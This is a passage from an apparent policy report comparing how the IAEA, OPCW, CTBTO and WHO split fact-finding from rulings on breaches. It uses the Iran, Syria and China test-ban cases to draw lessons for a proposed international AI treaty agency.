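Supporters of staff rulings can reply that a council would have no fewer conflicts of interest. Ministries depend on their national AI companies for technical advice, tax revenue and, increasingly, the tools they work with. In the United States, the task force's chairs and the companies' leaders together agreed the accord's deadlines for inspecting those companies, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A delegate from that government would be unlikely to criticize OpenAI on a council and might be too hard on DeepSeek, especially if the advice came from DeepSeek's American competitors.

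This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a council is neutral, but governments' biases are easier to see than an inspector's. Rivals on the same council also often have opposing biases, so American and Chinese delegates would each closely examine a case that the other wanted to dismiss. They would have much less reason to do so if both wanted the same thing, such as a loose reading of a limit that was slowing down laboratories in both countries. Members without laboratories might then be the only ones to object, and they would have the fewest experts of their own.

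A council would also rule on evidence that the staff had collected. If developers had captured the staff, the council would receive a reassuring report and probably accept it, so giving the ruling to governments would not protect against captured inspectors. It would protect states from false accusations by the staff, since governments would have to endorse them. Publishing the staff's findings before the vote would offer some protection against a council that wanted to shield a company, because the council would have to contradict the staff in public.

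## The IAEA and Iran

Most people who propose an AI agency have the IAEA's arrangement in mind, in which the staff establish the facts, a council of governments decides whether there has been a breach, and the Security Council decides what to do about it. Iran has been through this procedure twice, between 2002 and 2006 and again since 2019. Both times the staff gave the council of governments a detailed technical report, so we can see how such a council responds to one.

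### What the inspectors and the Board each do

Under Article XII.C of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it tells the state to correct it and reports the case to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. According to *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, the Board can take these steps together or one after another.

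The Statute also makes inspectors responsible for "determining whether there is compliance", so the staff could claim the power to name a breach themselves. In practice they leave it to the Board to declare non-compliance. In his *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* of June 2025, Rafael Grossi said that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and that its refusal to give early notice of new facilities was "contrary to its legal obligations". He did not call either non-compliance. The staff are therefore at level 3 on the scale of staff authority, and arguably halfway to level 4. No single government may give Grossi instructions, but he works under the control of the Board, which appoints him with the approval of the full membership.

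Governments have never agreed on what non-compliance means. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, points out that the term doesn't appear in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) or in the safeguards agreements that set out what each state must declare. The IAEA's glossary defines it as any violation of a safeguards agreement, but the glossary has no legal force. Alvira presumes that the Board has avoided a definition to leave itself room for unusual cases.

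The IAEA's Board has used its discretion over what to call non-compliance. In 2009 Iran admitted that it had been building an enrichment plant at Fordow without telling the agency. The Director General and the Board both called this "inconsistent with" Iran's obligations, but the Board did not find that it was non-compliance. Earlier that year the agency's legal adviser had used the same phrase about Iran's refusal to hand over reactor designs, adding that it was hard to call the refusal non-compliance in itself. A diplomat without legal training might struggle to explain the difference between the two terms.

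### Two findings, twenty years apart

The first case began in August 2002, when an Iranian exile group revealed undeclared nuclear sites in Iran. Inspectors visited them the following February. According to the US Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), the staff reported in June, August and November 2003 that Iran had secretly imported uranium, enriched some of it in tests with centrifuges and lasers, and separated plutonium.

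In October 2003 Britain, France and Germany persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections, and the Board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The arrangement broke down in August 2005, when Iran resumed converting uranium into forms it could enrich. The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 24 September. Iran then announced that it would restart centrifuge research, and on 4 February 2006 the Board reported the case to the Security Council.

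The second case began in 2019 and 2020, when inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites and found particles of processed uranium. Iran eventually blamed sabotage. The Board passed five resolutions asking Iran to cooperate, and in the last, in November 2024, it ordered the staff to produce a full assessment by the spring. They delivered it on 31 May 2025, concluding that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s and had kept leftover material or contaminated equipment at one site until 2018. The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June.

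| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 20 November 2025 | Demanded access and information | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Repeated the finding | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

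Russia and China changed sides between the two cases. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) shows that both abstained on the first finding, and both voted for the referral four months later. *UN nuclear watchdog finds Iran in non-compliance with its obligations*, by Brezar and Liboreiro, reports that they opposed the June 2025 finding, along with Burkina Faso. *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026) reports that they also opposed the 2026 referral, along with Niger. Russia and China lost both of these votes because no Board member has a veto. Under the superintelligence draft, China alone could have stopped either one.

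The Board needs only a majority of the members present and voting to refer a country to the Security Council for non-compliance. The Statute makes an exception for the budget, and the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* add a few others, but none covers non-compliance. The rules also treat a member who abstains as not voting, so there were 26 votes on the September 2026 referral of Iran. It needed 14 and received 23. *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, says that a resolution needs two thirds of the 35 members. That would be 24 votes, and the referral would have failed. FDD may have been thinking of the quorum, which is two thirds of the members.

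This rule makes a finding easier to pass but less impressive. In June 2025, 19 of the Board's 35 governments supported the finding. Iran's foreign ministry spokesperson used a similar count to criticize the referral, noting that about a third of the Board had opposed it or withheld support, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026).

### Where the time went

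In the first case, the finding came 684 days after the staff report of 10 November 2003, and the referral came 133 days after the finding. In the second, the finding came 12 days after the report, but the referral took another 454 days.

The Board's meeting schedule accounts for almost none of this delay. The average wait for a regular meeting is about 44 days, as calculated earlier, and any Board member or the Director General can call a meeting sooner, normally at 72 hours' notice. In June 2025 the Board was already in session and could have reported Iran the same day, but its resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), left the decision on when to report for later.

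The Board then let four more opportunities to report Iran's non-compliance pass, in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. The resolution's Western sponsors listed these postponements in a joint statement, the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). They called the duty to report "mandatory" and said of Grossi and his team, "They have done their job". This was an unusually frank admission from governments that had supported the delay. The Statute says the Board "shall" report non-compliance but sets no deadline.

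Technical doubt explains more of the six years before the 2025 finding. A few particles show that uranium was once at a site, but not how much there was or where it went. In 2023 the staff accepted that Iran had given a possible explanation for one of the three sites and dropped the matter. At the others, they could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden. But Iran caused much of this doubt by not answering questions and by cleaning up the sites. The Board found that Iran had failed to cooperate, and it could have said so well before 2025, because it did not need to know where the uranium was to reach that finding.

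The first case involved even less technical doubt. The 2005 finding cites the November 2003 report for the breaches, so the Board had had the evidence for nearly two years. The staff were still investigating other questions, and they had reported that Iran was correcting the failures. The Board made its finding only after Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, which its safeguards agreement allowed. The Board thus punished Iran for old breaches because Iran had abandoned a voluntary promise. The Board could move quickly when it wanted to. It found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004, less than three months after Libya admitted to a secret weapons programme and gave it up.

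Political delay can be useful. Between 2003 and early 2006, Iran kept most of its enrichment work suspended and let inspectors see more than its basic agreement required. It announced the end of the wider inspections two days after the referral. If the staff had been able to refer Iran in November 2003, the ruling might have come earlier, but with two years' less information. Waiting achieved much less in 2025 and 2026. By September 2026, the sponsors said, Iran was preventing all inspections on the ground.

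An AI treaty could keep this discretion and make it harder to abuse. For example, it could require the council to report a breach within 90 days unless a majority voted for a delay. Governments could still keep negotiating, but they would have to defend that choice in a new vote every three months.

Both of the Board's findings adopt the staff's conclusions and cite the report that contains them, and nothing in either case suggests that the Board misunderstood its inspectors. This weakens the argument that diplomats cannot follow technical evidence, but only partly, because nuclear accounting is older and more settled than AI evaluation. It also supports the argument that governments decide on other grounds even when they understand the facts. A Director General might not have ignored those grounds either. Grossi told the Board in June 2025 that he had been working closely with Tehran and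 Washington to support their negotiations, and a person in that position might well put off a ruling too.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

In August 2004, while the Board was holding back on Iran, South Korea told the IAEA about nuclear experiments it had never declared. Its scientists had used lasers in 2000 to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%, and in the early 1980s they had separated less than a gram of plutonium. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, reported in November that the quantities were not significant but that the experiments, and the failure to report them, were a matter of serious concern. The Board agreed with him, and it neither found South Korea in non-compliance nor reported it to the Security Council. Ten months later South Korea, by then a member of the Board, voted to find Iran in non-compliance.

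Iran had hidden a much larger programme than South Korea's for nearly two decades and had kept changing its story. South Korea had come forward itself, after accepting stricter inspections, and inspectors found no sign that the experiments had continued. These were good reasons for a milder response to South Korea, but under the glossary's definition it had still not complied.

The quantity of material cannot explain the difference either. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, counted six cases of non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's case involved about a tenth of a gram of plutonium, which its communist government had secretly separated in 1985. The new government disclosed it in 1992, and the Board reported the case to the Security Council for information. Romania came forward, as South Korea did, and had separated less plutonium, but only Romania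 is among the six.

South Korea was an American ally with many supporters on the Board, and its government did not want to be grouped with Iran and North Korea. The comparison is therefore fairly good evidence that the Board applied the label of non-compliance unequally, but weaker evidence that the result was unjust, since few people would have wanted sanctions on Seoul. Because nobody had defined non-compliance, the Board never had to explain which facts distinguished the two cases, and Iran can cite South Korea's case whenever it says that the Board is political.

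The staff might not have been fairer. In both the Iranian and South Korean cases, they described failures to report and left governments to decide whether these amounted to non-compliance. If ElBaradei had made that decision, he would have had to apply the same undefined term, and South Korea would have lobbied him instead of the Board. A written definition of non-compliance would have done more for equal treatment than moving the decision to the staff.

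An AI treaty would probably produce similar cases. A laboratory might discover that a training run went 2% over the limit because of an accounting mistake and report it the next day. If a council could only declare "non-compliance" or say nothing, it would be tempted to say nothing about friendly countries. The treaty could define minor and serious breaches separately. The staff could record every minor breach automatically, whichever country was responsible, and the council would rule only on serious ones.

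### Who gets the blame

Supporters of the IAEA's arrangement argue that it protects inspectors. The staff report what they found and governments make the accusation, so the accused state can be angry with the governments while it keeps working with the staff.

The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) blamed the finding on pressure from "certain powers" and emphasised the split among the Board's members. In 2026 Iran's ambassador in Vienna, Reza Najafi, called the resolution a "political tool", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). He said it had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality, which implies that the fault lay with the governments that voted for it.

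In 2025, however, Iran criticized the staff before the Board had voted. In its reply to the May report, in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran accused Grossi of abandoning his impartial role, relying on forged documents from Israel, and reopening questions that the Board had closed in 2015. Iran was entitled to ask where the evidence came from, especially since Israel had killed Iranian nuclear scientists. But inspectors took the uranium samples themselves, and Iran did not deny that the particles were there. The Board's 2015 decision could not have settled what samples from 2019 and 2020 meant.

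Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June, the day after the finding, and the United States joined in about a week later. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed the strikes to follow the resolution and used it as a justification. Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before the vote, so the finding probably did not cause the attack. Alvira stresses that a finding of non-compliance does not prove that a state is building a bomb, and the resolution expressed support for talks between Washington and Tehran, but neither the staff nor the Board could control how a government at war would use their findings.

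On 12 June, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it the next day, but the attack stopped the visit. *Kayhan*, a hardline Iranian newspaper, called for Grossi's execution as an Israeli agent. By the end of the month the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety, and on 2 July Iran adopted a law suspending cooperation.

Iran had retaliated against inspectors before. In 2022 it had the agency remove its surveillance cameras after a critical resolution. In September 2023 it barred several of the most experienced inspectors after Western governments criticised it at a Board meeting. Iran defends the barring as its right under the safeguards agreement, which does let a state refuse individual inspectors. In both cases Iran restricted the inspectors' work in response to what governments had said, so having a council make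 the accusation did not protect their access. It may even have put that access at risk, because Iran could bar inspectors more easily than it could punish Washington or Paris.

In September 2025, three months after the finding and the strikes, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume. Grossi would have found this much harder to negotiate if he, rather than the Board, had declared Iran in breach. Iran formally cancelled the agreement in November after the Board passed another resolution (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). But Iran had done nothing to carry out the agreement by then, so the resolution may only have given it an excuse.

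The Board's role seems to protect the staff's ability to negotiate more than it protects their reputation or access. An accused government knows that the finding rests on the staff's report, and it will attack the report if it expects to lose the vote. Letting the staff make the ruling too would probably make such attacks worse. It would also remove both sides' main excuse to keep talking.

### After the referral

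IAEA inspectors can now observe almost none of Iran's nuclear programme. They stopped nearly all their remaining work when the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The agency can't verify how much is left.

The referral has not restored access. Grossi urged Iran at a Security Council meeting in October to let his inspectors in immediately (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran replied in November that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). By then the staff were "increasingly concerned" about the plant at Isfahan, which they have still never seen (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly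 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

The first referral had much more effect. The Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, four of which imposed sanctions or other restrictions. Russia and China allowed those resolutions but are expected to veto new penalties. If the Director General had had the power to refer Iran unilaterally, the case could have reached the Council in June 2025, 454 days sooner, but Russia and China would probably still have vetoed new penalties.

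### The states the Board cannot judge

The Board has twice found against a country with powerful allies, but it has never ruled on a great power. The NPT requires full safeguards only from states without nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have voluntary agreements that let them choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection and exclude their weapons programmes. None of the six countries the Board has found in non-compliance had a permanent seat on the Security Council.

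The five, however, always sit on the Board that judges violations. The Statute reserves at least ten seats for the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the outgoing Board decides which members qualify. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) recounts how other states have argued about the remaining seats since before the agency existed. Twelve members currently belong to no regional group and so cannot sit on the Board.

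An AI treaty could not copy this bargain, because it would need to limit training runs in the countries with the most advanced laboratories. The United States and China can tolerate being outvoted on the IAEA's Board partly because the Board has no authority over their own weapons. An AI council with the same voting rule could outvote them on their own training runs, a risk they have never accepted at the IAEA.

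## What chemical-weapons and nuclear-test inspectors are allowed to say

The IAEA's staff report what they found, and governments vote on whether it was a breach. Two other arms control bodies divide the work differently. Staff at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can say whose helicopter dropped a gas cylinder. Staff at the body that monitors nuclear tests publish what their sensors recorded and leave governments to decide whether the source was a bomb.

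### How the OPCW's staff came to name culprits

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed more than 800 people. Reports of gas attacks continued, and in 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them. In 2015 the UN Security Council unanimously created a joint UN–OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. It blamed the Syrian military for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the Syrian state for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. Russia, Syria's main ally, ended the investigation by vetoing one extension two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out and another extension three weeks after it, as Talmon and Yadav (2021) recount in *Germany works to strengthen the international response*.

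Ahmet Üzümcü, then the OPCW's director-general, called the lack of attribution (naming those responsible) a "major gap", according to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*. Britain and 30 other countries took the matter to the OPCW's Conference, where every member has a vote and none has a veto. In June 2018 the Conference told the secretariat to identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The vote was 82 to 24, and the Stockholm research institute SIPRI counted 26 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, and Russia, China and India voted against.

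The Conference needs a two-thirds majority for such decisions. Like the IAEA's Board, it doesn't count abstentions, so 71 votes were enough. If abstentions had counted, the proposal would have needed 88 votes and failed.

The OPCW's 2018 decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use*, sets different rules for Syria than for other countries. In Syria, the OPCW's staff can name a culprit whether or not the government agrees. Elsewhere, they can help to identify one only if the country where the attack took place asks them to, even when that country's own government is the suspect.

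### Evidence from a gas cylinder

The staff's Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. It takes only cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has already found that an attack took place or likely took place. It can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, and the Syrian government refused to cooperate until Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024.

The team's fifth report, OPCW (2026), concerns a cylinder of chlorine that fell near a hospital in Kafr Zeita in October 2016 and injured at least 35 people. The investigators reviewed more than 15,600 files and 53 witness statements. They also examined what was left of the cylinder, which the OPCW had kept since 2017, partly to test the theory that someone had staged the scene. Laboratories studied the corrosion inside it and looked for traces of chlorine in its paint. For technical assessments, the investigators used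 outside specialists who had never worked on the case. They concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, an elite Syrian unit, had dropped the cylinder. The report also identifies the unit's commander, though the public version withholds the name.

The team's standard of proof is "reasonable grounds" for belief, based on a sufficient and reliable body of information. Fact-finding commissions commonly use this standard, which is lower than a criminal court's. Because the team states its standard openly, a government can accept a finding and still argue that it is too weak to justify a penalty.

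| Report | Attack | Time between them | Whom the staff blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | 3 years | Syrian air force |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | 3 years 2 months | Syrian air force |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | 4 years 9 months | Syrian air force |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | 8 years 5 months | Islamic State |
| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | 9 years 3 months | Syrian air force |

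The Marea report is some evidence that the staff did not automatically blame the Syrian government. The delays had several causes, including the late mandate and the lack of access, but they show that staff rulings can be slow. An AI agency could not wait this long to start collecting evidence, because a laboratory can delete its training logs in an afternoon, while corrosion on a steel cylinder lasts for years. The agency would need the right to copy records as soon as a suspicion arose, well before it decided who was at fault.

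### From the first report to Syria's suspension

On 8 April 2020 the OPCW's staff blamed Syria for the Ltamenah attacks, and governments decided what to do about it. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) sets out the steps. On 9 July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and its remaining weapons, and to clear up the gaps in its original declaration. In October the director-general reported that Syria had done none of the three. On 21 April 2021 the Conference suspended Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the council and to hold office, by 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to DW. The organisation had never suspended a member's rights before, according to *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021).

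Governments needed two decisions and 378 days after the staff's report to impose this fairly mild penalty. The suspension did not get the Assad government to cooperate. After Assad fell, the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, Newsday reports. The staff had said for years that they could not confirm Syria's declaration was complete, and they were right to doubt it.

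The 2021 decision said that Syria would regain its rights once the director-general reported that it had completed all three tasks, which in effect let the staff decide when the penalty ended. The Conference changed this in November 2025. The OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) let the council restore Syria's rights after "taking into account any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. The council restored them in July 2026. Few people would object to helping a cooperative new government, but the members evidently wanted to decide for themselves when to end the penalty.

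### The objections of Russia and India

Russia has never accepted the 2018 decision. Its ambassador argued in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin* (Shulgin, 2020) that only the Security Council may attribute responsibility, and that such a change to the Convention requires consensus. A statement published by the Russian Embassy in Nepal (2018) supports the first claim by arguing that only the Security Council may coerce states and that attribution is a major part of that power. Shulgin also warned that countries paying for the team through voluntary contributions would be buying its conclusions, and that an accused state would have no way to contest them.

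Talmon and Yadav quote Germany's answer that nothing in the Convention prevents the secretariat from identifying culprits, and that the members' own bodies would still draw the conclusions. The investigators likewise write in their reports that they cannot make final findings of non-compliance. The UN Charter also gives the Security Council "primary", not exclusive, responsibility for peace and security.

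Russia's claim that naming a culprit is a form of coercion fits poorly with how governments behave. Germany's foreign minister blamed Syria for Khan Shaykhun the day after the attack, and two days later the United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase. The joint investigation did not report for another six months. If one government may name a culprit within a day, it is odd to bar trained investigators from doing so after three years of work. Russia could reply that a staff finding carries more weight, but that is a reason to demand high standards from the staff. Because Russia had vetoed the earlier investigation, its position also meant that no international body could blame Syria.

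Russia tried to delay the start of the team's work and then opposed the OPCW's 2020 budget, apparently to deny the team funding, according to Al-Bab (2020). Neither attempt stopped the investigations. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* (2025) shows that Russia still held the same position seven years after the vote.

India's objection deserves more attention because India was not protecting an ally. The Indian Embassy in the Netherlands' *Explanation of Vote by India on the Draft Decision by UK* (2018) says that the decision gave the director-general "unprecedented and unchecked powers" and made the investigator a judge as well. The Convention bans the use of chemical weapons under all circumstances, so once the staff have said that the Syrian air force dropped sarin, governments have almost nothing left to interpret. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally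 accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* described the 2020 report as the first time the secretariat had formally charged a member state with using chemical weapons. Formally, the staff were only publishing factual findings, level 3 on the scale of authority, but in practice they came very close to level 4, naming a breach.

The same could happen under an AI treaty that banned undeclared chip clusters, because a report that one existed would come close to a finding that the treaty had been broken. The government could still blame a private laboratory, whereas it would be harder for a government to deny responsibility for its air force.

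Syria lost only the ability to keep the question of its guilt open through attribution alone. It kept its membership, and it kept its vote until other governments took that away. Losing that ability is a real loss of sovereignty, though a smaller one than Russia and India described. A great power would lose the same ability and would probably mind more, because it usually has enough allies on a council to keep such questions open indefinitely.

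### Salisbury and Ukraine

In March 2018 someone tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for technical help. The OPCW's report confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say which state was responsible. The Conference had not yet given the staff the power to assign blame, and a sample can show what a poison is and how pure it is, but not who put it on Skripal's door handle. British police later charged three Russian intelligence officers, relying partly on travel records and camera footage.

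Similarly, AI evaluators might be able to show that a model found on a server has a banned ability, but not who trained it.

Under the 2018 decision, Britain could now ask the staff for help in naming the culprit, and so could Ukraine. But when the OPCW visited Ukraine to collect evidence about CS, a tear gas that the Convention forbids in warfare, it produced a report of the older kind. RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point* says the report neither decided whether anyone had used the gas as a weapon nor identified a perpetrator, and adds that many observers blame Russia. The Syrian reports show that staff can name a state with a powerful protector, but they are much weaker evidence that staff would name the protector.

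### The removal of José Bustani

The OPCW's members had already shown they could remove a director-general. José Bustani, a Brazilian, became the first director-general in 1997, and the members renewed his term by acclamation in 2000. In March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked the council to call for his resignation. It accused him of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. Bustani has long said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention, which would have sent inspectors there and made it harder to argue for war.

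The motion won 17 votes, with 5 against and 18 abstentions, and failed because the council requires votes from two thirds of all its members. The United States then called a special session of the Conference, which dismissed the director-general on 22 April 2002 by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Fewer than half of the states taking part voted to dismiss him, but the Conference disregards abstentions. That rule made it easier to remove him and to give the staff more power in 2018.

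Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. *Judgment No. 2232* says that the Conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at the "insistent request" of the United States, that the Conference's reasons were extremely vague, and that he had no hearing before an impartial body. It does not settle what Washington's motive was. In July 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded him the pay he would have earned up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then he had been out of office for almost 15 months, and he did not ask to return. The judgment could not undo the warning that his dismissal had sent to later directors-general.

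An AI agency could allow its director-general to be dismissed only for serious misconduct, and only after an independent panel had heard the case. The superintelligence draft lets its council end the director-general's term early, which seems to risk a repeat of what happened to Bustani. But the council acts by consensus, so neither the United States nor China could dismiss the director-general without the other's agreement. Their vetoes would at least provide that protection, though they also make a finding of breach almost impossible.

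### What the test-ban treaty leaves to governments

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but is not in force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The treaty's organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, which detect vibrations in the ground and the sea, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases.

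CTBTO staff analyse this data and send the results to member states. Under the treaty's protocol, final judgements about the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". That puts the staff at level 2, interpreting data for members who draw their own conclusions.

If the nuclear test-ban treaty entered into force, a state that suspected a secret test could request an on-site inspection. A 51-member council would have 96 hours to decide, and approval would require 30 votes. Negotiators settled on 30 to satisfy China, which wanted more than a simple majority of 26. An accused state could therefore escape inspection if 22 members voted no, abstained or stayed away. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it, so members who abstain or stay away make an inspection more likely.

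### The 2026 accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had held a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used "decoupling", which PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) describes as exploding the device in an underground cavity that weakens the seismic waves. As of 17 February, no other government had confirmed the claim.

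The CTBTO responded the same day. In *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected no event on that date "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this. He said the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

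On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave the time of the alleged test and its magnitude, about 2.75, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that the signal came from PS23, one of the CTBTO's own stations, in Kazakhstan. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, and the staff could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

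The two statements are compatible, and JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) sets them side by side. But a reader could easily have taken the first as clearing China and the second as a retreat. The first statement did not mention the tremors, which the public learned about only after Washington drew attention to them. Even staff who may only describe data have some influence over how people see a dispute, because they choose what to describe first. Floyd could have avoided this problem if his first reply had included everything the network recorded on that date.

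A rough calculation shows why the staff couldn't say more. For an explosion in hard rock, seismologists often relate magnitude m to yield Y, in thousands of tonnes of TNT, by

m ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

A magnitude of 2.75 gives a yield of about 5 tonnes. A well-built cavity is often said to hide an explosion up to 70 times larger, or about 380 tonnes. The same tremor could have come from a modest mining blast, a small earthquake or a muffled nuclear test. The formula is only approximate, especially for such a faint signal, but a more precise formula would not remove the ambiguity. Ben Dando, a seismologist at the Norwegian monitoring institute NORSAR, similarly told NPR that "we can't really confirm or deny" that a test took place, in a report carried by Connecticut Public (2026).

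An inspection would be the obvious next step, but none is possible until the treaty is in force, and that depends partly on the accuser and the accused. An inspection would also have come very late, because the accuser waited more than five years, and the council's 96-hour deadline is of little use after such a delay. Inspectors look for argon-37, a radioactive gas that underground nuclear explosions produce and that loses half its radioactivity every 35 days. Nearly 60 of those periods had passed by the time of the accusation. Drilling might still find longer-lived traces if the inspectors knew exactly where to drill.

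China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing pretexts to resume its own tests. That suspicion had some basis, since DiNanno had brought up President Trump's announcement about American nuclear testing immediately before he accused China. Washington used a reading from the CTBTO's station to support a conclusion the CTBTO had not drawn. Neither government seems to have accused the CTBTO's staff of bias. Iran and Russia treated inspectors much worse after the inspectors had published conclusions, so the CTBTO may have protected itself by saying less.

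The two governments then dealt with the matter largely without the organisation. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that American officials had quietly been talking with China about its nuclear arsenal. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, links the experiment to the kind of test China is accused of hiding.

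### Whether data can restrain a great power

For large explosions, the data alone may be enough. The CTBTO's network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests, and it would detect an American or Chinese test of similar size. Everyone would know what had happened, so a verdict from the staff would add little. No great power is known to have carried out such a test since 1996. This is partly because these countries already had large arsenals and could study their warheads by other means, but the near certainty of exposure must also make a large test less attractive.

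Below 500 tonnes, the data neither stopped Washington from making its accusation nor obliged Beijing to explain the tremors. Giving the staff power to issue a verdict would not have helped much, because they could honestly have said only that they didn't know. Investigators in Syria had plenty of evidence but, until 2018, no authority to say who was responsible. In the Chinese case the evidence was missing, and more authority would mainly have put pressure on the staff to guess about a great power.

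An AI treaty would have the same problem if it set limits below what inspectors can detect, as the superintelligence draft probably does. A limit that covered only very large sites would be much easier to enforce without a verdict from anyone, but it would allow a lot of the training the drafters want to stop.

An AI agency's data would also be harder for governments to check than a seismic reading. Governments and universities have their own earthquake sensors, which is why Dando could form an independent view. Training logs would come from inside one company, which would object to sharing them with a rival government. Most states would have to rely on the staff's summary, so they would need to place a lot of trust in the agency even if it were allowed to publish only facts.

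## The World Health Organization's emergency declarations

Supporters of strong staff authority can cite the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), who can already declare a global health emergency without a vote by any council of governments. States agreed to this in 2005 largely because outbreaks had spread faster than governments could negotiate, and supporters usually make the same argument about AI.

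### How one official declares an emergency

The power to declare an emergency comes from Article 12 of the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 parties. A "public health emergency of international concern" is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the current procedure. A director-general who thinks there is an emergency consults the country where the outbreak is happening. If the country agrees, the director-general asks a committee of outside experts what to recommend. If the two still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. The country may put its case to the committee but can't delay the meeting.

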